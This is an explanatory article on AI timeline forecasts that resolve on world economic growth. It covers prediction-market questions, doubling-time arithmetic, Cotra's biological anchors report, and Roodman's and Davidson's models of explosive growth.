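# Timeline forecasts and forecasting questions that resolve on world output growth

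## What does it mean for an AI forecast to resolve on world output growth?

Most forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence concern what machines will be able to do, such as pass an exam or replace a programmer. A smaller group concerns the economy, and counts transformative AI (AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution) as having arrived once world output grows far faster than it ever has, with the threshold often set at 30% in a single year. Since 2020, researchers, users of forecasting websites and a few people betting their own money have made numerical forecasts about such growth. Their numbers differ widely, partly because the forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions.

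One of the plainer questions, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2043?*, is open on Manifold, a website where users trade play money on future events. Traders put the probability at 45% in July 2025. Like every growth question, this one has eight parts, and changing any of them can turn a yes into a no.

| Part | What it settles | In the Manifold question |
|---|---|---|
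| Quantity | What has to grow | Real gross world product |
| Threshold | By how much | To more than 130% of the base |
| Base of comparison | Measured against what | The highest level of any earlier year |
| Time window | Over what interval, and by when | A single year, before 2043 |
| Condition | What must happen before the forecast applies | Nothing |
| Cause | What must bring the growth about | Anything |
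| Data source | Whose figures count | World Bank, IMF, UN or a similarly credible body |
| Judge | Who decides | The question's author |

The resolution criteria are the written rules that fill in these parts. They deserve close attention because a forecaster can predict events correctly and still lose a bet on a technicality. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, prediction market users have coined a rude word for someone this happens to.

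### What has to grow

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. Including only final goods and services avoids double counting. For example, the flour a baker buys enters the total only through the price of the bread. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also describes GWP as world population multiplied by average income. The two definitions roughly agree because whatever people spend on goods and services becomes somebody's income.

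"Real" GWP is adjusted for price changes. If every price doubled while output stayed the same, nominal GWP would double and real GWP would not change. Without this adjustment, high enough inflation alone could resolve the Manifold question.

Real GWP has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, by Davidson's figures. Recent growth is similar: the IMF's October 2026 outlook puts it at 3.5% in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Growth of more than 30% a year, which Davidson and others call explosive growth, would be about ten times the usual rate.

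Forecasters chose growth as a criterion because people disagree about what counts as human-level intelligence, and an effect on the world economy is easier to pin down. When drafting a question for the forecasting site Metaculus, nostramus called such an effect "more concrete". The factor of ten comes from the Industrial Revolution, when world growth rose from roughly 0.1% to 1% a year. The same acceleration today would raise growth from 2–3% to 20–30%.

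One benefit of resolving a forecast on world output growth is that economists' evidence bears on it. Davidson's longer report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), starts from the point that if economics gave strong reasons to expect 3% growth until 2100, it would rule out transformative AI this century under a growth definition, whatever computer scientists thought about AI.

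GWP is a total, so population growth raises it even if nobody gets richer. A forecast can resolve on other quantities too. An earlier bet that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *Explosive Growth Bet* would also pay out if world energy consumption rose to 130% of its previous peak.

### The other seven parts

Whether a forecast resolves positively can depend on which earlier level of output is used for comparison. The Manifold question's title refers to growth in a single year, which most people would measure against the year before. Suppose that a disaster cut world output from $100 trillion to $75 trillion, and that output returned to $100 trillion the following year. Growth on the year before would be 33%, but the world would be no richer than before the disaster. Manifold's rules exclude this case by measuring against the highest earlier level. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*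 (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the same measure for the same reason. This measure is always at least as strict as the year-on-year one, since output that is 30% above its earlier peak must also be at least 30% above the previous year's level.

The time window includes both a deadline and an interval over which to measure growth. Davidson describes explosive growth as sustained growth of 30% a year. Manifold's question needs only one such year, even if growth then returns to 3%. This isn't far-fetched, because one of the three routes to explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu consider is a large and perhaps temporary jump in output, caused by automating many tasks in a short time.

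Growth in annual totals also lags the start of a boom. If an economy stands still until the end of June and then grows at an annual rate of 30%, its output for that calendar year will be only about 3% above the year before. The next year's increase will be 26%, still below the threshold, even though the economy grew at a 30% rate throughout that year. A boom that begins shortly before a question's deadline may therefore not meet the threshold in time.

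Manifold's question has no condition, but some Metaculus questions apply only if human-level AI arrives first. If it never does, forecasts on those questions are void rather than right or wrong.

Manifold's question doesn't require a particular cause either. Its title doesn't mention AI, so a boom caused by something else would count just as much. A writer can add the requirement, as in Manifold's *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?*, but then somebody has to establish what caused the growth. According to that market's notes, resolution should wait for "reasonable attribution analysis" from bodies such as the OECD or the IMF. That may take a long time, because national accounts record how much an economy produced but not the causes. Leaving the cause out makes a question easier to settle but a worse measure of AI, and no wording avoids this tradeoff.

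The main choice about data is whether to use published figures or the true values they are meant to measure. Manifold's rules use published figures, and a report of the jump from one credible institution would be enough, though the question's author may reject numbers that look unreliable. Erdil and Besiroglu also mean measured output, provided that statistical agencies work at least as well as they do in today's richest economies, for example by including new kinds of products. A bet between Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, who formerly led Open Philanthropy, instead resolves on what real GWP was "conceptually, as opposed to officially", as Caplan records in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*.

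On Manifold, the question's author then applies the rules. In the Karnofsky bet, Caplan does, although he has money on the outcome and must say whether it is plausible that he lost. Metaculus has a series of questions on Caplan's bets that also resolve by his public statements, with "yes" meaning that Caplan won, under the rules reproduced in Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will Bryan Caplan win bet that global temperature will not rise...*. The choice of judge need not cause trouble if growth is 3% or 60%, but it would matter a good deal at 29% or 31%.

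### Growth rates and doubling times

Some questions give a yearly growth rate and others give a time in which output must double, so comparing them takes a little arithmetic. If output grows at a rate g each year, after T years it is (1 + g)^T times its starting level. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

For 30% growth, g is 0.30, and the formula gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.262, or 2.6 years. The steady annual growth rate that multiplies output by M in N years is g = M^(1/N) − 1. A doubling in four years therefore requires 2^(1/4) − 1, or 18.9% a year.

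| Growth each year | Doubling time | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.34 |
| 6% | 11.9 years | 1.79 |
| 7.2% | 10 years | 2.0 |
| 9.1% | 8 years | 2.4 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.0 |
| 18.9% | 4 years | 5.7 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

Ten years of 6% growth raise output by 79%. At the usual 3% a year, world output takes about nine years to grow by 30%, while explosive growth would achieve the same increase in one year.

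The table also shows how much two "extreme" forecasts can differ. Karnofsky wins his bet if real GWP in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or if it falls to half that level. Quadrupling in 20 years requires average growth of 7.2% a year, which would be extraordinary for the world as a whole. That is less than a quarter of the rate needed for the Manifold question, but it has to last for two decades.

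A four-year doubling of world output and a single year of 30% growth can both occur, but neither implies the other. Four years of 19% growth double output without any year coming near 30%. One year of 31% growth followed by three ordinary years at 3% passes the 30% threshold but leaves output only 43% higher after four years.

### Four kinds of forecast

Even when two people forecast the same event, they may state their beliefs in forms that look contradictory. Four forms are common.

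Manifold's 45% is the probability that explosive growth happens by a given date. Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts into one number, covers the same event but gives the probability that it won't happen. Its question, *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet that real gross world product will...* (2024), is about Caplan's bet with the forecaster Matthew Barnett that GWP will not pass the 130% line by January 1, 2043. The forecast stood at 85% in November 2025, which leaves about 15% for explosive growth, a third of Manifold's figure.

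A median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The other 50% covers both later dates and the possibility that the event never happens, though people often read the median as a prediction that the event will happen on that date. In November 2025, the 114 forecasters on Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130% of...* (2020) gave a median of January 2055 for the first year in which world output exceeds 130% of every earlier year.

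A conditional probability applies only if another event happens first. On Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow by at...* (2020), 174 forecasters gave a 58% chance that world GDP would grow by at least 30% in a single year within 15 years of human-level AI. Converting this to an unconditional probability of such growth by a given date also requires the chance that human-level AI arrives early enough.

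If a forecast is reported without its condition, one person's view can look like two different views. Davidson's post puts the probability of AI-driven explosive growth this century at 10% or more, while Erdil and Besiroglu report Davidson's view as 30%. The 30% figure is conditional on sufficiently advanced AI existing, and the 10% figure also includes the chance that it doesn't arrive in time.

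The last type is the point forecast, a single growth rate for a single year. Barnett's Metaculus question *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* (2020) had an answer of 3.79% in November 2025, from 36 forecasters. Because this is one number in the middle of a range, it gives very little information about the far end, where explosive growth would be, even though it looks like a forecast of business as usual.

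All four can come from one set of beliefs. For example, an invented forecaster, Ines, gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2037 and a five-in-six chance by the end of 2060. If it arrives, she thinks there is a 60% chance that explosive growth begins five years later and continues at 35% a year. In all other cases, she expects growth to stay near 3%.

If human-level AI arrives, she thinks there is a 60% chance of a year of 30% growth within 15 years. Explosive growth before 2043 requires the AI to arrive by the end of 2037, which she considers 50% likely, so her probability of explosive growth by then is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Her median date for explosive growth is 2065, because she gives the AI a five-sixths chance of arriving by 2060, and five sixths of 60% is 50%. Her forecast for growth in 2042 is about 3%, since 70% of her probability lies near that figure.

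Ines believes that explosive growth is more likely than not once human-level AI exists, but that it probably won't happen before 2043 and that growth in 2042 will most likely be ordinary. These beliefs are consistent. Her point forecast for 2042 also depends on whether she reports the median, which is about 3%, or the mean, which is 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 35%, or 12.6%. She doesn't expect growth of 12.6% in any scenario.

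The median date is the most sensitive of the four. Suppose Ines reads a good paper on bottlenecks and lowers her probability of explosive growth given human-level AI from 60% to 45%. Her probability of explosive growth before 2043 falls from 30% to 22.5%, a change few people would notice. But her median date moves from 2065 to never, because she now gives explosive growth less than an even chance of ever happening, even if human-level AI is certain to arrive.

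## What did the biological-anchors report forecast?

The practice of defining transformative AI by a growth rate comes largely from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI and when someone could afford it. The "anchors" are biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs, from which she estimated the amount needed. Davidson reports that she put the probability of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100.

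Cotra published the report as a four-part draft. She announced it in September 2020 in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*, and warned that it might contain errors. She also asked people not to share the key graphs on social media, because the conclusions weren't yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

### The definition

Cotra defines transformative AI as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming that people use it "everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". The AI forecaster Kokotajlo quoted this definition at the end of 2020 in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, and wrote that it seemed to have become the standard one.

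Davidson states the definition as growth of roughly 20–30% a year but leaves out the words in brackets. In Davidson's version, the AI "drives" world output to grow this fast, so the growth has to be happening. Under Cotra's wording, a model that could have this effect counts as soon as it exists, even if companies take fifteen years to adopt it and growth stays at 3% in the meantime.

The range also starts below the usual threshold for explosive growth, so a decade of 22% growth would satisfy Cotra's definition but not the Manifold question.

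In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the AI-risk podcast AXRP, Cotra conceded that the definition isn't concrete. In practice, she forecasts a proxy, which is when somebody can afford to train one model that would be transformative if many copies of it were at work.

### How much computation?

Cotra measures computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. She starts from a central estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. After considering how sophisticated the AI designs of 2020 seemed compared with the brain, she estimates that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP per second.

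That is the cost of running the model. Training it costs far more, and for her main group of anchors she uses this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", roughly the time a person would take to do the same amount of thinking. P is the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Cotra estimates it at about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain, by assuming a ratio of computation to parameters similar to that of existing networks. K and α describe how much more data larger models need, so K × P^α is the number of rounds of practice. H, the horizon length, is roughly how long each round must last before it's clear whether the model did well.

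The horizon is short for some jobs. A model that answers customer service calls can learn from each call within minutes, and Cotra suspected that much of the learning happens word by word. She thought that networks trained on short-horizon problems could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work that people do. A transformative impact might require abilities that only prove useful over years, like those that natural selection shaped over whole generations. She considered any horizon from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

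Because H multiplies everything else, this uncertainty carries through to the total. Cotra's median requirement is about 10^31 FLOP at the short end and about 10^38 at the long end, ten million times as much. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, even the lower figure amounts to 10^15 subjective seconds, or about 32 million years of practice.

These "neural network" estimates, for short, medium and long horizons, make up three of the six anchors. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, and has a median of about 10^28 FLOP. The genome anchor also uses the brain's computation but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor is based on the computation it took for natural selection to produce human brains, which Cotra estimates at 10^41 FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*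 revises this to an upper bound of 2 × 10^40, a small correction compared with the range the anchors span.

Cotra then combines the anchors by giving each a weight. The three neural network anchors get 65% in total, according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. All six together get 90%, and according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, the other 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. David Roodman, an economist who reviewed the draft in April 2020, objected mainly to this "ecumenical" approach in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. The objection is understandable, because a mixture of anchors that span thirteen orders of magnitude has to be very wide, and its middle depends heavily on weights chosen by judgement.

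### When could somebody pay for it?

A project can afford the training run once its budget buys more FLOP than the run requires. Cotra projects the budget, the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and the number of FLOP required forward from the 2020s.

In her projection, the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, up to a total improvement of perhaps two million times by 2100. Better algorithms also halve the amount of computation required every two to three years or so, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. Over a decade, these rates make a dollar's worth of hardware 16 times as powerful and cut the requirement about tenfold (taking three years per halving), so a fixed budget achieves about 160 times as much. Even if neither trend hit its limit, covering the ten-million-fold gap between the short and long horizons would take about 32 years, so changing the assumed horizon length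 can move a forecast by decades.

The budget also grows, until it reaches 1% of the annual GDP of the largest country. Cotra reasons that a country might spend 1% of GDP on such a project for five years, somewhat more than major technology programmes received in the past, and that the final training run would use a fifth of the money. In 2020, 1% of US GDP was about $210 billion.

The report runs the projection for every anchor and mixes the results into a probability, for each year, that the required computation is attainable by then. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports this probability as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts it at about 46% for 2050. Cotra's own overall median was 2050, the source of Davidson's rounder number.

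The forecast is much less stable for near dates than for distant ones. For 2036, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* cites Cotra's best guess of 18%, along with 2% on her conservative assumptions and 45% on her aggressive ones. Hadshar compared the forecast's inputs with forecasts by superforecasters (people with a tested record of very accurate forecasts) and found substantial differences on hardware prices, budgets and algorithms.

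### From an affordable model to a growth statistic

These steps give a date when somebody could pay to train transformative AI, and none of them describes the economy after it arrives. The date is a forecast about growth only because Cotra defines transformative AI by its effect on growth.

Economics enters the calculation in two places, but neither produces a forecast of the growth rate. The first is an input: Cotra assumes that the GDP behind the budget ceiling grows by 3% a year until 2100, which would raise the American ceiling from $210 billion to about $510 billion in 2050. The second is the horizon length, where Cotra uses an economic argument about how capable the model must be. She doubts that short-horizon models would be enough, partly because automating 5% of human work would fall far short of an industrial revolution. She also notes that earlier technology has already automated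 most of the work people did in 1500, mainly farming, with little long-run effect on the share of people who are employable.

So the claim that a model of roughly brain-like size would make the world economy grow ten times as fast rests on the definition. A reader who doubts it can keep the definition and raise the computation requirement until the model is capable enough, which makes the date later. Or she can accept the date as one for human-level AI and treat growth as a separate question, which Davidson's economic reports address.

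Many readers have in effect taken the second option without saying so. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, describes the report as being about when human-level AI would arrive. His February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls the result an AGI timeline and judges a date around the 2050s no longer plausible. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.) A later report from Open Philanthropy notes that transformative AI is the official target but that the same framework can forecast AGI. If the calculation depended on growth, changing the target from transformative AI to AGI would change the numbers.

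To get a growth figure from Cotra's date, a reader has to assume at least four further steps. Somebody must train the model. Businesses must then start using it, which involves laws and habits as well as software. They must also invest in whatever the AI can't supply for itself, such as factories and power stations. Finally, the extra output must show up in GDP.

For deployment, Cotra's own figures give an idea of how many copies could start work at once. A project that gets through 10^31 FLOP in a year has machines that perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP per second. When training ends, the same machines can run some 32 million copies at human speed, equal to about 1% of the world's workforce of 3.5 billion. Unless the copies are far more productive than people, that won't raise growth tenfold, and their owner would first have to build a lot more hardware. With a requirement of 10^38 FLOP, the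 same arithmetic gives about 90,000 copies for every worker on Earth, and hardware wouldn't hold anything up. If transformative AI turns out to be cheap to train, it may come early and still take longer to affect the economy. (Algorithms that made training cheaper without making the model cheaper to run would reduce both numbers.)

The additions can change a forecast a lot. Suppose a reader accepts the 50% chance that the model is affordable by 2050. She thinks it 80% likely that somebody would then train it within two years, and 60% likely that world growth would pass 30% in the official figures within eight years after that. These numbers are invented and not especially pessimistic. Multiplying them gives a 24% chance (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6) of explosive growth by 2060 from models affordable by 2050.

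Cotra's forecast leaves hardly any room for such delays. Slow adoption can't postpone transformative AI as she defines it, because her definition assumes that people already use the software wherever it is profitable. On the time between being able to afford the model and having it, Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, says only that readers can "roughly" treat the affordability chart as showing the probability that transformative AI has been developed. The computation requirement may already include some time for research. Open Philanthropy's later framework defines it as the computation experts of 2020 would need to train the system after about two to five years of experiments. But Cotra's overall median is slightly earlier than the median of her affordability model, so she can't have added any net delay to the model's result.

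### Objections to the growth definition

Kokotajlo thinks world GDP is overrated as a measure of AI timelines, mainly because AI could take over the world before GDP accelerates. Cotra's bracket partly answers this objection, since a model can count as transformative before output changes. But nobody could then use growth statistics to tell whether such a model had arrived.

In the comments under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, because growth would presumably speed up in a few countries first. If countries with a quarter of world output grew by 30% and the rest by 3%, world output would grow by less than 10%. But he thought most of his objections also applied to the national measure.

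Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objects to the anchors themselves. He argues that the computation a brain uses is a very poor guide to how much an AI will need, because engineers won't build AI the way evolution built brains. If he is right, even the date when somebody can afford that much computation has little to do with when AI arrives. Holden Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard, but argues in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is still useful for putting rough limits on the date. That is a reasonable defence of the report as a forecast of AI, and it fits the width of Cotra's distribution. The defence is weaker for a forecast of growth, because limits on when somebody can afford to train a model don't limit how long the economy then takes to respond.

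## How did the explosive-growth report reach "at least 10%"?

Cotra's calculation ends when somebody can afford the model, but two of her colleagues at Open Philanthropy studied economic growth. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a curve to twelve thousand years of world output and projected it forward. A year later, Davidson examined how much to trust such a projection and put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at 10% or more. He reached this figure by multiplying two rough judgements, one about AI and one about growth, and nearly all of his argument concerns growth.

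### Why a power law fits

Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people who each produce about $400 a year, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion (in 1990 dollars, adjusted for purchasing power). The early figures are rough. But most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so output before then changed mostly because population did, and historians have some evidence about population, such as Chinese and Roman censuses.

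A constant growth rate fits this history poorly because the rate has risen enormously. Davidson reports that in Roodman's data, growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The rise from 0.03% to 0.3% took about 6,400 years, but the rise from 0.3% to 3% took only about 500. Simply extending this pattern gives 30% annual growth within decades.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, captures this by making the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

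growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is GWP, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, the economy grows at a constant rate. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. For any B above zero, output follows a power law in the time left before some date t*:

Y = (s × B × (t* − t))^(−1/B)

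Output goes to infinity as t approaches t*, which Roodman's fit puts in 2047. On a chart with logarithmic scales for both output and the years remaining until 2047, the curve is a straight line, and the historical data lie close to it.

The formula also implies that the growth rate equals 1/B, or about 1.8, divided by the number of years left. In 2020, with 27 years left, the rate is about 7% a year. It reaches 30% when about six years are left.

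There is an economic reason to expect this shape. An idea, unlike a machine, can be used in every factory at once. Roodman illustrates the consequence with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so in the next generation each input grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Another generation would multiply output by 49.

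Textbook growth models avoid this result by assuming that labour and technology grow at rates set outside the model. Roodman points out that these models therefore assume steady growth rather than explain it. When he allows output to affect all the inputs, steady growth almost never occurs.

### What the randomness adds

A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman adds them with a method borrowed from finance, where similar equations describe share prices:

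dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The part multiplied by dt is predictable. It combines reinvestment, which speeds up growth as Y rises, with a constant rate of decay or gain, δ. The last term adds a random shock at every instant, where dW is a step of a random walk and σ sets the size of the shocks. Each run of the equation produces an alternative history. Output explodes by 3000 BCE in one of Roodman's twenty examples, perhaps because the wheel was invented a thousand years earlier, and still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE in others.

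Starting from actual output in 2019, Roodman's fitted model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes, although he had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The median date for the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. According to Davidson, the same model gives a median of 2043 for the first year of growth above 30%, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

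The model gives explosive growth a 50% chance by 2043, close to the 45% chance Manifold's traders gave it of happening before that year. The model uses no information about AI, though, so the agreement is weak evidence that either forecast is right.

These probabilities all assume that the equation is right. The 16-year range covers random shocks and imprecise estimates of the four parameters, but not the possibility that growth works differently. Roodman chose the form of the random term partly because it keeps the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misstate how much randomness there has been in economic history. When the model starts from 10,000 BCE instead of 2019, its median date for infinite output is 1527.

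Roodman notes that the model assumes every innovation spreads around the world instantly. Real innovations take time to adopt, and such delays rule out infinite output but not a very large boom. He considers AI the most plausible cause of one. When he adds depletable natural resources to the model, output explodes and then collapses. He therefore takes the projection as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could either boom or collapse.

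### How badly the model fits recent growth

To test the model, Roodman fitted it only to the data before a given date and then checked where the next observation fell in the range of predictions. He did this for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019. If the model were right, the observations would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Instead, those for 1820, 1870 and 1913 fall above the 90th percentile, so growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted. The observations for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 fall between the 20th and 30th percentiles, so recent growth has been slower than the model's median prediction.

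A single result at the 25th percentile would be unsurprising, but four independent results would all fall below the 30th percentile less than 1% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, though, because the worst run was picked out after the results were known. Davidson calls the conflict moderate and says it would look smaller if the model let a shock in one period carry over into the next.

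The richest countries are a harder test because they can't grow by copying anyone richer. American income per person has grown steadily at about 1.8% a year since 1870. Davidson estimates that the departure from accelerating growth is two to three times as large in these countries as in the world total, because it has lasted about 120 years rather than 50. When Roodman fitted his model to French income per person, every observation after 1870 fell below the median prediction. For the world as a whole, the model's prediction of 7% growth for 2020 is twice the actual average of the previous two decades.

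An earlier use of the same kind of curve is also discouraging. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to 2,000 years of population data and predicted, not very seriously, that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. According to Roodman, the population growth rate instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

Davidson also thinks the data before 1600 are so poor that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE until then. In that case, growth would have risen in one slow step between 1500 and 1900 instead of accelerating over a long period. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed drafts of Davidson's report, has proposed this view. In a comment under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any B above zero leads to infinity. Roodman is right about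 the mathematics, but if growth rose in a single step, no one value of B describes the whole period.

Davidson attributes the slowdown to falling birth rates. Until about 1880, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Since then, people in industrial countries have had fewer children as they became richer. This ended the feedback loop, and growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards.

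He concludes that Roodman's model is a poor guide to the future unless AI can replace human workers. If it can, higher output would again lead to more workers, this time artificial ones, and growth could accelerate as it did before 1880. This would explain why the model has failed since 1900 and when it might work again. But the forecast, which originally needed no assumptions about AI, now depends completely on whether AI can replace human workers.

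Davidson built a variant of Roodman's model that starts from today's growth rate, for readers who prefer to extrapolate without a theory. Its median date for explosive growth is 2082, about 40 years later than Roodman's, and its 80% range runs from 2035 to 2870. When he also gives older data less weight, the median moves to about 2090. He trusts this variant more than Roodman's original for forecasts based on past growth alone.

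He also refitted Roodman's original model to shorter periods. Its forecast depends much more on how far back the data go than on how accurate they are. The model still gives explosive growth by 2100 a more than 50% chance if the data begin in 1300 or earlier, but not if they begin in 1600. Moving individual data points to the edges of their uncertainty ranges, as Roodman did, changes the median date by less than five years.

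### Three readings of history

Davidson sorts the possible attitudes to this record into three "stories".

| Story | What it relies on | What it implies up to 2100 | When Davidson gives it more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Steady growth of about 2% a year in the richest countries' income per person | Growth stays near its recent rate or slows down | For the near future, and if AI can't replace workers |
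| Explosive | Accelerating world output since 10,000 BCE | Growth reaches 30% a year | For longer periods, and if AI can replace workers |
| Ignorance | Past accelerations that nobody fully understands | Nobody can confidently rule explosive growth in or out | If no theory of growth seems trustworthy |

Based on the two trends alone, he would neither expect explosive growth nor rule it out. The standard story is based on more recent and more reliable data, and it is consistent with an older expert survey whose mean forecast was 2.1% annual growth in income per person. The explosive story is based on a much longer record, which matters more when the forecast covers 80 years.

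If AI becomes a very good substitute for human labour, he is inclined to trust projections somewhere between Roodman's model and his own variant, although he doesn't consider any model reliable in that situation. Without such AI, he prefers the standard story, particularly a version in which growth slows.

Davidson prefers that version because rich countries have needed more and more researchers to keep growing at 2%. He thinks it is about 75% likely that population growth, which supplied those researchers, ultimately explains the recent steady growth. The UN expects population growth to slow considerably this century, so if he is right, income growth will slow too. He sees only about a 20% chance that some other mechanism will hold growth steady until 2100.

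### Multiplying the two probabilities

The headline figure comes from a short calculation:

P(explosive growth by 2100) > 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.10

The 30% is a lower limit on the probability that sufficiently advanced AI arrives early enough for annual growth to reach 30% by 2100. This includes the time the economy needs to speed up, so AI that arrives in 2099 wouldn't count. The one third is a lower limit on the probability that explosive growth follows if such AI arrives. Their product, 10%, is therefore also a lower limit, and it leaves out explosive growth from causes other than AI.

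For the AI factor, Davidson relies on other people's forecasts and an earlier report of his own, which define human-level AI slightly differently. The table combines their probabilities of human-level AI by 2080, a date that leaves the economy 20 years to respond, with two possible values for the growth factor.

| Source of the AI forecast | Human-level AI by 2080 | Explosive growth, if it follows 1/3 of the time | Explosive growth, if it follows 1/2 of the time |
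|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's earlier report, from historical analogies | 15% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Survey of AI researchers, less optimistic wording | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| Survey of AI researchers, more optimistic wording | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Cotra's anchors | 70% | 23% | 35% |

Using only the AI forecast from Davidson's earlier report would give a probability below his 10%, while using Cotra's anchors would give more than double that 10%. The two AI forecasts differ by a factor of nearly five, far more than the two growth factors do, yet Davidson says that AI timing is not a focus of his report.

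"At least 10%" is also not Davidson's best guess, so quoting it as his forecast makes him seem more sceptical than he is. In the post that accompanied the Open Philanthropy report, he gives a central estimate of around 25% and says that it isn't stable. The report's outline gives about 30% for explosive growth by 2100. If that is the source of the 30% that Erdil and Besiroglu attribute to him, their figure isn't conditional on advanced AI after all.

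Davidson considers a slowdown more likely than an explosion. In the same post, he gives a probability of at least 25%, with a central estimate of about 40%, that by 2100 the world economy will be doubling only every 50 years or so. That is growth of 1.4% a year, less than half the recent rate. His central estimates leave only about 35% for everything between near-stagnation and explosive growth, including the growth of about 3% a year that most people would call normal.

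### The gap between 25% and 80%

Davidson concludes that economics gives no good reason to reject Cotra's 80% probability of transformative AI by 2100. This removes one objection to her estimate but doesn't show that it is right. His own central estimate for the probability of explosive growth is less than a third as high.

How much the two disagree depends on what the 80% refers to. Davidson's post for Open Philanthropy uses it in one passage as the probability of human-level AI by 2100, and in another as the probability of AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year.

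If the 80% refers to human-level AI, Cotra and Davidson hardly disagree, since multiplying 80% by one third gives 27%, close to Davidson's central estimate. If it refers to growth, their estimates differ widely, and the slightly lower threshold in Cotra's definition can't explain much of the difference. Her calculation doesn't estimate how the economy responds to AI, so the 80% makes more sense as a forecast of the technology. Davidson's number is the more suitable of the two for forecasting growth.

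### The main objections and Davidson's answers

Growth of 30% is far above anything on record. China grew a little under 10% a year for four decades, largely by catching up with richer countries. Davidson thinks the lack of precedent is why Bryan Caplan, who has bet against explosive growth, gives it an extremely low probability. Davidson replies that the same argument, made in 1750 when growth had never exceeded 0.3%, would have wrongly ruled out the 3% growth of the twentieth century. This is a good reason not to treat the highest growth rate so far as a limit, but it is not much evidence that the next jump will come by 2100. Davidson accepts that a tenfold rise by then would be quicker than any earlier one.

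The economist William Nordhaus devised seven tests for early signs of explosive growth and applied them to American data up to 2014. The tests used statistics such as wages, productivity and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. Five showed no movement towards explosive growth, and the other two showed movement so slow that growth would not become explosive until around 2100. Because of these results, Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040, but he did not significantly lower it for 2050 to 2100. He argues that trends in machine learning would give earlier warning than national statistics. That is reasonable, but it also means that the tests are weak evidence against explosive growth in the second half of the century.

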